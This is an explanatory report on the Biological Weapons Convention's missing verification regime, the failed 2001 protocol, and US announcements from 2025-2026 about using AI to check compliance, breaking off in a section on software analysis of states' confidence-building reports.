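# The US policy of using AI to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention

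## The treaty and why it has no way to check compliance

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty that bans the development, production, acquisition and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. Unlike the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, it has no verification system. It has no inspectors, and its members have never agreed on a routine for checking whether one of them is cheating. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and using AI for this purpose has since become US policy. Lucas Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called the announcement unexpected,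 understandably, since the United States had rejected the last serious verification proposal in 2001.

People in this debate often use "compliance", "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably, but the differences matter. Compliance means that a state party, a country that has joined the treaty, is keeping its obligations. Monitoring is the collection and analysis of information about what states are doing. One government can do it alone, with satellites, spies or a search engine, and can keep the results to itself. Verification is an agreed process of gathering and judging information to decide whether states are keeping to a treaty. If a US satellite photographs a suspicious laboratory, that is monitoring. The photograph becomes part of verification only if the other parties have agreed to accept such photographs as evidence and have settled who interprets them.

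How much certainty verification must provide is an open question. *Compliance and verification* (2025), a CBW Events report by Richard Guthrie on treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, says that delegates repeatedly described compliance as the goal and verification as the means. They generally accepted that no system would be perfect, but nobody said how imperfect a system could be and still be worth having.

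### What Article I bans

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, make, acquire or keep microbes, toxins or other biological agents if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines, and protective work includes testing masks and detectors. The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile purposes. It does not list use itself among the forbidden acts, because the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited it. Parties treat the BWC as banning use too, because using a weapon requires having one.

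The convention has no list of forbidden germs. An agent counts as a weapon because of the purpose for which somebody holds it, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The agent's type and quantity are evidence of that purpose. A vaccine maker may lawfully grow anthrax bacteria, while a state that grows the same strain to fill bombs is in breach. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known and also a common cosmetic treatment, so a drum of it would need explaining but a clinic's supply does not.

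In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding point out that the wording covers gene editing and even pathogens designed with AI, none of which the drafters could have listed. But they also note that intent is very hard to prove and that states can disagree about what the definition covers. When Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft in 1996, Denmark and the Netherlands took the view that the convention does not cover insects.

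A fixed list of banned organisms and amounts would be easier to check but also easier to evade, since a weapons programme could pick an organism not on the list or stay just under the limit. Russia pressed for definitions of banned "types and quantities" during the negotiations of the 1990s, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) says this would have narrowed the ban.

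### The other articles and the institutions

Article III forbids parties from giving biological weapons to anyone, or helping or encouraging anyone to make them. Article IV requires each party to take the national measures needed to prevent such activity on its territory, which is how the treaty applies to companies and individuals.

Articles V and VI are the nearest thing the treaty has to a compliance procedure. Under Article V, parties agree to consult one another about any problem that arises. Cuba invoked it in 1997 over the crop pest, and the consultation ended without a definite conclusion. Under Article VI, a party may ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and all parties must cooperate if the Council does. But each of the Council's five permanent members, all of them parties to the treaty, can veto an investigation. Russia invoked Article VI in 2022 with allegations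 about US-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Other Council members dismissed the claims as disinformation, and Russia's request failed.

Under Article VII, parties promise to assist any party that a violation has exposed to danger, but there is no procedure for triggering that assistance, as Arms Control Law's *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'* notes. Article X gives parties the right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes it as part of a bargain in which states give up the weapons and accept controls on condition that the controls do not hinder their peaceful work in biology. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), each party decides for itself what the article requires, and their interpretations differ widely. Some regard any refusal of an export licence for peaceful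 goods as a breach. The governments that care most about Article X have usually refused to discuss verification unless Article X is discussed too.

The Secretary-General's Mechanism, which is separate from the treaty, is the UN procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General assembles a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The mechanism covers only use, so it cannot investigate a hidden programme that has never released anything. Its best-known investigation, in Syria in 2013, concerned chemical weapons. Some delegations at the August 2025 talks wanted to leave the mechanism unchanged until a verification system was in force. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review it, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe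 Mechanism* (2026).

The treaty's permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small UN office in Geneva that the states parties pay for. It supports their meetings and collects the confidence-building measures (CBMs), yearly reports that parties have agreed to exchange about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and related matters. The 2022 review conference increased the unit from three staff to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five officers and an intern working there in December 2025. By comparison, the body that runs the chemical weapons treaty employs some 500 people. CBW Events noted that one proposed set of meetings would cost an estimated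 US$600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the biological weapons treaty's annual budget, which implies a total budget of about US$2 million.

Nearly every country has joined the treaty. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 states parties and four states that have signed but not ratified. Egypt and Syria are among those four, and Israel has neither signed nor joined. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 parties, but the UN's figure matches the order in which the newest members, Comoros and Kiribati, joined in 2025.

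### Why biology is harder to inspect

Nuclear inspection consists largely of accounting for material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only large, distinctive plants can make either. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state could build one weapon. States declare what they hold, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. If the inspectors' findings don't match the declaration, the state has to explain why.

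The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on declared factories. The US ambassador Donald Mahley (2001) explained why this works in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*. The ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses, but for economic reasons they are made in a limited number of plants, which have recognisable features because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. Every state must declare these plants, and inspectors visit them regularly. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious for that reason alone.

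Biology offers neither advantage. Its equipment is normally dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and weapons purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and Mahley argued that almost any biological facility of any size could be diverted in this way. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, and that their locations kept changing.

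Inspectors also cannot keep track of quantities when the material multiplies. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes has, given enough nutrients, more than a billion descendants after ten hours. A state therefore does not need a stockpile. It can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow the rest when it wants it, and the amounts that matter militarily are small compared with those needed for chemical weapons. If inspectors are on their way, the staff can kill the culture and sterilise the vessels with the same steam lines that any drug factory uses between batches. Traces of DNA may survive the cleaning, but many dangerous organisms also occur in soil, sick animals and ordinary research, so a trace may have an innocent explanation. Fluegel reports that some specialists have come to believe that true verification of the BWC may be impossible.

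### The Soviet programme

The drafters knowingly left inspections out of the treaty. The Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory, and Western governments, several of which had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use, settled for a ban without inspections. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, yet it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a party to the ban. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, ostensibly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated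 meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, and the Soviet Union denied them. The dispute stalled because no one had the right to inspect the site.

Human testimony finally exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992, thirteen years after the leak. US monitoring had found evidence within months of the leak, but that evidence had not settled the matter. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on reciprocal visits to one another's sites, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

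### VEREX and the draft protocol

The end of the Cold War made governments willing to try again. In 1991 the parties asked a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as interviews, sampling, medical examinations and permanently installed instruments, required access to a site. Others could be carried out off-site, including surveillance of scientific publications, data on transfers of equipment, satellite imagery and declarations by states. The experts found that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. Much of what people now propose to do with AI is on the group's list of off-site measures.

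A special conference in 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, an addition to the treaty that states could join. By 2001, after six and a half years of work, the group had a 343-page draft full of square brackets around disputed wording. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, cut this down to a 218-page "composite text" of suggested compromises. Under its main provisions, states would declare certain facilities, receive visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another party suspected a breach. Supporters wanted the visits to make any government that was thinking of starting a weapons programme less sure of keeping it hidden, though they did not expect the visits to catch a programme already under way.

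On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states endorsed Tóth's text (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001). On 25 July, Mahley announced that the United States could not support it, "even with changes".

His main reason was that the protocol would not detect anything. US officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which most countries would have refused, would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. No declaration could cover all the relevant sites, so states would declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". Most of the visits would also be to countries that are unlikely to be building weapons, because most of the world's biotechnology is there.

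The United States also objected that the protocol could harm its biodefence programme and its companies. The programme was the largest that any participant had described, and full declarations would have revealed too much about it, while partial ones would have left room for a cheat to hide. Visitors to a company could infer its market size from its production capacity, or learn its methods from the layout of its equipment. A rival could also make an unfounded accusation, and refuting it later would not undo the commercial damage. Mahley also doubted that the Senate would ratify the text, and he objected to other delegations' demands that national export controls end once the protocol came into force.

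The decision had critics in the United States. Two weeks beforehand, James Leonard, a former US ambassador, told a House subcommittee that the protocol was imperfect but that finishing it would still make the country safer, according to the introduction to Mahley's testimony from the same day, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, writing for the Arms Control Association, had warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake".

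Pearson and colleagues, three British academics, replied to the US statement section by section. They held that several of its concerns had no basis in the protocol's text and that Washington had judged the protocol by the wrong standard. The protocol was one part of a "web of deterrence", alongside export controls, defences against disease and the prospect of a firm response to any use, and no part had to be sufficient alone. They also doubted that Washington's dissatisfaction was as long-standing as Mahley claimed. The United States had submitted 16 of the more than 450 working papers in the negotiation, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa, and the American papers did not read as if their government rejected the whole approach. Six days before the announcement, the G8 foreign ministers, including the American one, had welcomed efforts to agree on measures to strengthen the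 treaty.

Mahley had the stronger argument on detection, because nobody showed how an occasional visit to a declared site would expose a programme at an undeclared one. But his statement also conceded that the text already contained protections for biodefence that the United States had demanded, and that some of its own conditions for ratification could in theory allow abuse. That made it awkward for the United States to complain about loopholes, since it had asked for some of them. Software may help with one of his objections, the difficulty of keeping track of tens of thousands of changing sites, because that is a problem of information. It has much less to offer when a visit finds only clean steel vessels, since what is missing then is physical evidence.

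The protocol might not have succeeded even with US support. Iran had insisted throughout the talks that export control arrangements be abolished, and defenders of the US decision argued that the talks were already heading for deadlock. At the review conference later in 2001, the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the group never negotiated again. The Obama administration kept the Bush administration's position on the protocol. In 2009 Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, said that "a legally binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security".

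### The Working Group

Formal work on verification resumed only after the 2022 review conference, which created the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention. The group is open to all states parties, and its task is to identify, develop and recommend to them "specific and effective measures, including possible legally binding measures". Its seven topics are compliance and verification, cooperation under Article X, scientific developments, confidence-building, national implementation, assistance under Article VII, and the treaty's institutions and finances. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats that the group does not supersede or change the 1994 mandate. Some states can therefore still argue for resuming the protocol negotiations where they stopped.

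The Working Group decides by consensus, so any one government can block its decisions, and it can only make recommendations. The parties will decide at the next review conference, in 2027, whether to act on its report. The group had not finished its work when its last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

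### Classifiers and language models

Proposals to use AI for this purpose mostly involve two kinds of program. One is a machine-learning classifier, which learns from examples to sort items into categories. To build one that picks out purchases of laboratory equipment that look like weapons work, a developer collects thousands of past purchases and labels each one "suspicious" or "ordinary". The program computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers, and at first those answers are useless. A training procedure repeatedly compares the answers with the labels and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After training, the classifier gives each new purchase a score from 0 to 1, and a person decides how high a score must be for an analyst to look at the case. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones.

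The score measures resemblance to the training examples, which is a difficulty here because very few biological weapons programmes are known. A related technique, anomaly detection, needs no examples of weapons programmes. The software learns what normal activity looks like and flags any departure from it, so it may flag a new vaccine plant as readily as a weapons laboratory.

A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word, then trained further to follow instructions. It can then translate a procurement notice, extract the names and quantities, compare the notice with a hundred other documents and list the contradictions. Current models can also work as agents, running searches and operating other software over many steps with little supervision. They still make mistakes, and the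 mistakes are written as fluently as the rest of their output. A model's explanation of how it reached a conclusion may also differ from the computation that produced the conclusion, which is a serious drawback for a government that has to justify an accusation to other governments.

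## What the United States has announced and done

### The speech of 23 September 2025

Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute address to the UN General Assembly on biological weapons. Neither the White House nor the State Department published his prepared remarks or an accompanying plan. The best record is a video and transcript from the American broadcaster PBS. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an essay on the disarmament blog The Trench, uses them to identify which parts Trump read from the teleprompter and which he improvised. He read fairly complex sentences briskly and in a monotone, and improvised in simpler, chattier ones. The method is informal, but the two styles are easy to tell apart even in the transcript.

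On this reading, the script included a call for every nation to stop developing biological weapons, a claim that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and a complaint that many countries were continuing dangerous research. It also included the announcement that Trump's administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Trump improvised remarks about nuclear weapons, which he described as too powerful ever to use, and about AI after the announcement. "Let's see how good it is," he said, adding that it could be dangerous but could also do tremendous good. It is unclear whether "it" meant the verification system or AI in general, but according to The Trench, he probably meant AI in general.

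The difference matters because the agencies concerned normally review the scripted parts of a presidential speech. The Trench reasonably infers that the whole administration had endorsed the announcement, but agencies can approve a sentence without working out what it would involve. The blog also reports an unconfirmed rumour from Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pressed for the passage late in the drafting. If true, this would help explain why no background papers existed.

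Trump did not explain what information the system would analyse, who would operate it or who would judge its findings. He named no agency, cost or date. He said he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role", but did not mention the Working Group in Geneva, which was already discussing verification. He also did not say whether the system would need a new legal agreement, or whether inspectors would follow up its findings.

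The word "enforce" adds to the difficulty. States enforce a treaty after they have established a breach, for example through sanctions or the Security Council. Software might help them establish the breach, but enforcement depends on whether governments are willing to act.

The script also did not distinguish weapons research from risky peaceful research, which the treaty treats differently. Trump spoke of risky work on "bio-weapons and man-made pathogens". Many scientists think it is reckless to make a virus more contagious in order to study it, but under the general purpose criterion this is lawful if the purpose is peaceful. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. Even if it did, an accident during peaceful research would not in itself breach the convention. An AI system for finding dangerous experiments would therefore search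 for different things from one for finding weapons programmes, and Trump's words could describe either system.

News organisations and commentators soon made the plan sound more definite than it was. NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) turned a stray clause in the transcript about meeting "the top leaders of the world" into a plan to meet international leaders about the project. The idea of a cloud-based network comes from commentary, in particular a November 2025 article on Foreign Policy Blogs, and not from officials. Georgetown Security Studies Review, not the US government, made the sensible proposal to use AI to analyse states' declarations and public data from outside their territory, with humans making the decisions.

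### DiNanno's address in Geneva

The public heard nothing further about the project for more than two months. The obvious place to present a proposal was the Working Group's session in Geneva from 8 to 12 December 2025. A proposal would have fit the group's draft report, which included an idea for a new body to develop concrete measures for detecting and deterring violations, but the United States did not submit a working paper. US diplomats briefed several other delegations shortly before the session and announced a lunchtime event for 15 December, the first day of the annual meeting of states parties. The meeting lasted only that day because Russia blocked its agenda.

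The main speaker at the lunchtime event was Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security. American officials of that rank seldom come to BWC meetings. An observer who has attended them for 29 years, writing in The Trench, could recall only three earlier visits, by John Bolton in 2001, Ellen Tauscher in 2009 and Hillary Clinton in 2011. Those three spoke in the meeting itself, whereas DiNanno spoke at a side event, a talk that a delegation organises alongside the official business. A side event puts no proposal before the states parties, and nobody has to respond to it.

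The claims in the US flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), were also modest. The first question on the programme was "What exactly is AI?", and the advertised topic was how AI and other technologies "have the potential to contribute" to implementing, verifying and enforcing the treaty.

DiNanno began by quoting President Richard Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons and then blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on what was probably risky research. About halfway through he came to AI, which he said "could strengthen BTWC implementation, enhance compliance, and possibly support eventual verification measures". (BTWC is another abbreviation for the same treaty.) He listed five uses:

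1. Improving the yearly reports known as confidence-building measures.
2. Helping governments collect the information for those reports and fill in the forms.
3. Flagging research that might be a problem.
4. Supporting each country's own capabilities. Under this heading DiNanno put monitoring the supply chains relevant to the treaty, spotting a biological incident early, and investigating incidents better, including attribution, which means working out where an organism came from and who was responsible.
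5. Better screening of orders for made-to-order DNA, so that criminals or terrorists cannot buy the starting material for a weapon.

Few of these uses would help catch a cheating government. The first two concern reports that a government writes about itself, and a government with a secret programme would operate the software itself. Most of the fourth concerns a country's oversight of its own territory. The fifth is aimed mainly at private customers, since a state that wants dangerous DNA can make it in its own laboratories. DiNanno connected the fifth use with Article IV, on national measures, and Article X, on peaceful exchange. The connection with Article IV is straightforward, but The Trench described the one with Article X as harder to follow. DiNanno may have meant that reliable screening would make companies more willing to sell abroad.

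Using AI to flag research and investigate incidents could expose another government's conduct. But DiNanno described no step at which states would agree on what the evidence showed, and without one these uses amount to monitoring. He returned to verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" about measures that might lead to effective verification and did not mention AI.

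There is a reasonable case for starting with such modest uses. The VEREX experts had put their hopes in combinations of measures, and better declarations would help almost any combination. A promise of a complete system within a year would have been less believable. DiNanno also acknowledged that AI raised political, legal and technical problems that still needed solving. His word "eventual" was much more cautious than Trump's speech. It was close to what American officials had been saying since they rejected the protocol in 2001, that effective verification did not yet exist.

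The other speakers came from the Department of Energy, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. They talked mostly about other applications, such as tracking pandemics in real time and designing drugs and vaccines. The point most relevant to the treaty came from the Department of Energy's scientific adviser, who said that AI tools are replaced so often that somebody must keep checking their reliability and the quality of their input data. A representative of a non-governmental organisation then asked how the government would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked and keep people from losing confidence in it. According to The Trench, the panel avoided the questions.

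### March 2026

DiNanno went further in written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026). He said his department was trying to make the AI verification system a reality, "not sometime in the distant future, but in the very near term", and dropped the earlier qualifiers "possibly" and "eventual". He did not explain what had changed since December, describe the system or define "the very near term".

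In the statement, DiNanno assigned the work to the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which the State Department created in 2025 by merging two older bureaus. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw runs the bureau. DiNanno told the senators that its staff were working with other agencies to respond to the President's call, but he did not name the agencies or say what each was contributing.

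He gave no budget for the system either. The five bureaus and several offices under him had a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion, most of it foreign assistance, for work on issues ranging from drug cartels to arms sales. His list of the new bureau's early successes, none of which concerned the BWC, included nuclear cooperation agreements, more than 100 diplomatic requests to stop missile-related shipments, and a doubling of visa denials meant to protect sensitive technology.

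A report published the same month described AI-based monitoring of compliance with the treaty as official US policy. The document behind that report has not been found, so it is unclear which agency it names, whether it includes funding or a deadline, and exactly what it commits the government to do.

A promise to monitor would commit the United States to much less than a promise to verify or enforce. The United States already monitors other countries, and the State Department must report to Congress every year on whether they are keeping their arms control agreements. In recent editions, it has accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive biological weapons programmes. AI could help the analysts who prepare that report without any new agreement among the convention's members. Verification would require other governments to agree on a process. Enforcement would require somebody to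 act on the findings. The United States can do some of this alone, under a 1991 law that provides for sanctions against governments that the President finds have used chemical or biological weapons.

Several publications from early 2026 are easy to mistake for the missing document. On 12 March, the National Defense University, a military university in Washington, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, presented *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, which carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy. In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, an opinion article in *National Defense Magazine*, Annett (2026) set out six abilities that an AI verification system would need and insisted that humans make the final judgements. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) wrote *Preventing Biological Weapons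 Proliferation* for SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, rather than for the US government. It covers the use of AI to monitor laboratory activity and to classify goods for export controls.

### What makes a US policy official

A president can make US policy by announcing it, but in practice it matters more whether anyone has orders to carry it out and how hard it would be for a later administration to drop it.

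| Form | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or testimony | States a position and gives officials a reason to act | Officials change the position or stop working on it |
| Strategy | Sets priorities and often gives agencies tasks | A new strategy replaces it |
| Presidential directive, such as an executive order or a national security memorandum | Orders agencies to act, often by a set date | The President or a successor revokes it |
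| Statute | Binds the executive branch and can authorise spending | Congress repeals or changes it, the law expires, or a court strikes it down |

A directive has much more force than a speech but can be withdrawn just as quickly. On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI. A directive also cannot provide funding, because federal agencies can spend only what Congress has appropriated. Statutes last longer. DiNanno testified that a defence law had created the post of senior adviser on AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain. A secretary of state cannot simply abolish a post that Congress created. The bureau working on the AI system took its present form in a departmental reorganisation, so a later secretary could change it more easily.

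The known US statements about AI and the BWC all belong in the first row. DiNanno's testimony is fairly strong evidence that no public directive on the subject existed in March 2026. He cited executive orders by number when he discussed nuclear energy, cartels, arms transfers, space and shipbuilding, but on the BWC he cited only the UN speech. If a public order had told agencies to build the system, he would probably have cited it too. There could still be a classified directive, or a strategy that he had no reason to mention.

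Nixon followed his speech renouncing biological weapons, which DiNanno quoted in Geneva, with a written instruction to officials. On the same day, 25 November 1969, he issued a decision memorandum that required the Secretary of Defense to recommend what to do with the existing weapons. Officials could carry out this instruction, and others could check whether they had.

The Trump administration has also set policy on dangerous biological research in the United States. Trump signed an executive order on the subject in May 2025, and the White House published a detailed policy to carry it out in July 2026. That took fourteen months, longer than Trump had originally allowed. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban federal funding for biological research that uses AI, but has a new oversight body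 review how researchers use it.

Even a statute would govern only what the United States does and would place no obligations on other states parties. If the United States wanted them to accept an AI system as part of the treaty, it would have to put a proposal to them, usually starting with a working paper.

### Staff, agencies and money

The State Department leads, but it could not build the system alone. The Department of Energy's laboratories have powerful computers and the scientists to run them. The health department knows the pathogens and the laboratories that work with them, and the intelligence agencies hold secret information about foreign programmes. These agencies will disagree about who pays and who may see which information. The White House's National Security Council staff are normally responsible for settling such disagreements.

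The administration has heavily cut the White House staff who work on biological security. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* says there were as many as thirty by the end of the Biden administration. After the cuts, according to The Washington Post, at times nobody there worked solely on the subject. The Atlantic Council article acknowledges that the old arrangement was flawed because a separate pandemic office kept preparations for outbreaks apart from other biodefence work. Merging the two could have been an improvement if enough people had stayed to do the combined work.

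A former official told the Post that the administration had "kneecapped" its own ability to make policy "that would have staying power", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal After Firing Researchers*. The official spoke anonymously and may have had reasons to be critical, but the administration's record on DNA screening offers some support for the claim. Trump had asked for revised screening rules by August 2025. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Post's reporting, noted that the deadline had passed and no new order had appeared. Revising those rules was far simpler than verifying a treaty, because they concerned American companies and customers and a framework from the previous administration already existed.

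The Pentagon has been more active. Its leading official in this area is Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for defence against chemical and biological weapons. He was a senior health official in Trump's first term and helped lead the effort to develop a COVID-19 vaccine quickly. On 12 March 2026 he gave the main speech at the launch of the deterrence framework. More than 100 senior people attended, including representatives of the Joint Staff and the State Department, according to *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework* (Tune, 2026).

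At the event, Kadlec described a campaign of "biodeterrence", which is summarised in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The campaign includes training and preparation so that American forces can keep fighting after a biological attack. It also continues an existing programme that secures dangerous materials and limits what adversaries can learn. It relies on "AI-enabled attribution" to identify whoever is behind an attack and hold them accountable. Upholding the BWC is one of its stated commitments.

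Attribution and verification may use some of the same software, but they have different purposes. Attribution generally begins after an organism has appeared somewhere it should not be. It deters attacks by making potential attackers expect to be identified. Verification is meant to find a weapons programme earlier, when there may be no outbreak and no sample. The Pentagon can develop attribution tools without consulting other governments, which probably makes progress easier. An American tool that traced a pathogen to a foreign laboratory could support an accusation under the treaty, but the accused government would not have agreed to the method beforehand.

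Trump's directives on AI from June 2026 do not seem to have advanced the project. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models, and a national security memorandum of 6 June told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while testing it more thoroughly. Klare's detailed account of both, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), mentions no provision on the BWC. The memorandum may refer to the treaty in passing, but Klare was writing for an arms control journal and would probably have noticed a programme to verify compliance with it. The "verification" called for in a passage he quoted means checking that AI software works properly.

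The memorandum could still affect the project. If the verification system counted as a national security system, its developers would have to meet the new testing requirements. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with AI suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare connects this with a dispute in which the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wanted to limit military uses of its model, Claude. A verification system that depended on one company's model could lose access to it because of a dispute unrelated to biology.

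The publicly known contracts and prizes are small and pay for work related to compliance checking. In March 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was offering $180,000 in prizes for software that could trace the origin of biological sequences, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University. Entrants had to process petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data in near real time. By September, the Department of Homeland Security was offering up to $999,990 for AI that could identify biological threats in environmental data, according to a later issue of the Pandora Report (2026). Only US citizens and permanent residents could enter that competition, which is normal for a domestic programme but awkward for a tool that other countries would have to trust.

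The closest thing to a budget for the AI effort is a planned award from the bureau that leads it. HigherGov's *Countering Biological Weapons Threats and Protecting U.S. Biotechnology*, an entry in a database of government contracts, shows that the bureau expected to award between $2.1 million and $5 million in the fourth quarter of 2026. The work includes better locks and computer security for laboratories, partnerships with companies, and promoting American standards abroad. This would make pathogens harder to steal, but it would not check whether governments were complying with the BWC. The sum is still large compared with the BWC's annual budget of about $2 million, and a bureau that can spend this much on laboratory security could probably afford a small trial of an AI verification tool.

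## Using AI to read states' own declarations

The easiest trial would use the confidence-building measures (CBMs), the reports that governments already send to Geneva each year. The first two of DiNanno's five uses concerned these reports. Any state party can read all of them, so the United States could start analysing them without a new agreement or entry to any laboratory.

States agreed in 1986 to exchange the reports in order to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". People often call them declarations, but Daniel Feakes, who heads the ISU, told delegates in August 2025 that they are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and that governments did not design them for assessing compliance (transcript of *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, United Nations, 2025).

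### What the forms ask

The six forms are lettered A to G, with no D because the states parties abolished that form in 2011. A cover sheet, form 0, summarises the others.

| Form | What it asks about | Public records to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest level of containment: name, address, funder, size and type of work | Laboratory websites, scientific papers |
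| A, part 2 | National biodefence programmes: aims, funding, contractors and sites | Defence budgets, contracts |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease and similar events caused by toxins | Public health reports, news |
| C | Policy on publishing research and spreading knowledge | Journals |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Statute books |
| F | Past offensive and defensive weapons programmes | Archives, histories |
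| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | Drug regulators' licence lists |

The forms last had a major revision in 1991, and they leave a good deal out. Form G does not cover plants that make animal vaccines, though Russia has proposed adding them. A factory that grows bacteria to make enzymes may not be covered by any form.

In each country, an official called the national contact point gathers answers from several ministries and files the report for the previous calendar year by 15 April. Reports can be in any of the UN's six official languages, and most are in English. UNODA's *How to submit* encourages states to upload a PDF but says they can also send paper copies by post. Most reports arrive as e-mail attachments. Of the 102 that the ISU had received by mid-August 2025, 30 had come through its website.

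The number of states submitting declarations is rising from a low base. The 2025 annual report of the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) counted 113 submissions, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* Governments had restricted 74 of these (65 per cent) to other states parties. The total equals the record set in 2024, so it may be the 2024 figure or an equal one for 2025. The ISU had received 108 submissions for 2025 by 12 September that year. No total for 2026 was found. Smith and colleagues calculate that 60 of the 189 parties filed every year from 2020, 76 filed in some years and 53 did not file at all.

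At a workshop in late 2024, the ISU polled about 60 contact points. Only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other states' reports, and 29 per cent said they never did. The ISU publishes statistics on how many reports arrive but does not analyse their contents. Software could at least read all of the more than 2,300 reports that have accumulated since 1987. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, the reports have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance, partly because participation is low and there are doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

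### From a PDF to a question

The software would first turn each file into text. This is easy with a typed document, but with a scan the program has to recognise letters in an image and may misread 180 square metres as 130. The software would then translate the text. The ISU's website already offers machine translation among the six UN languages. The program should keep the original beside the translation, because one institute's name can be translated into English in three different ways.

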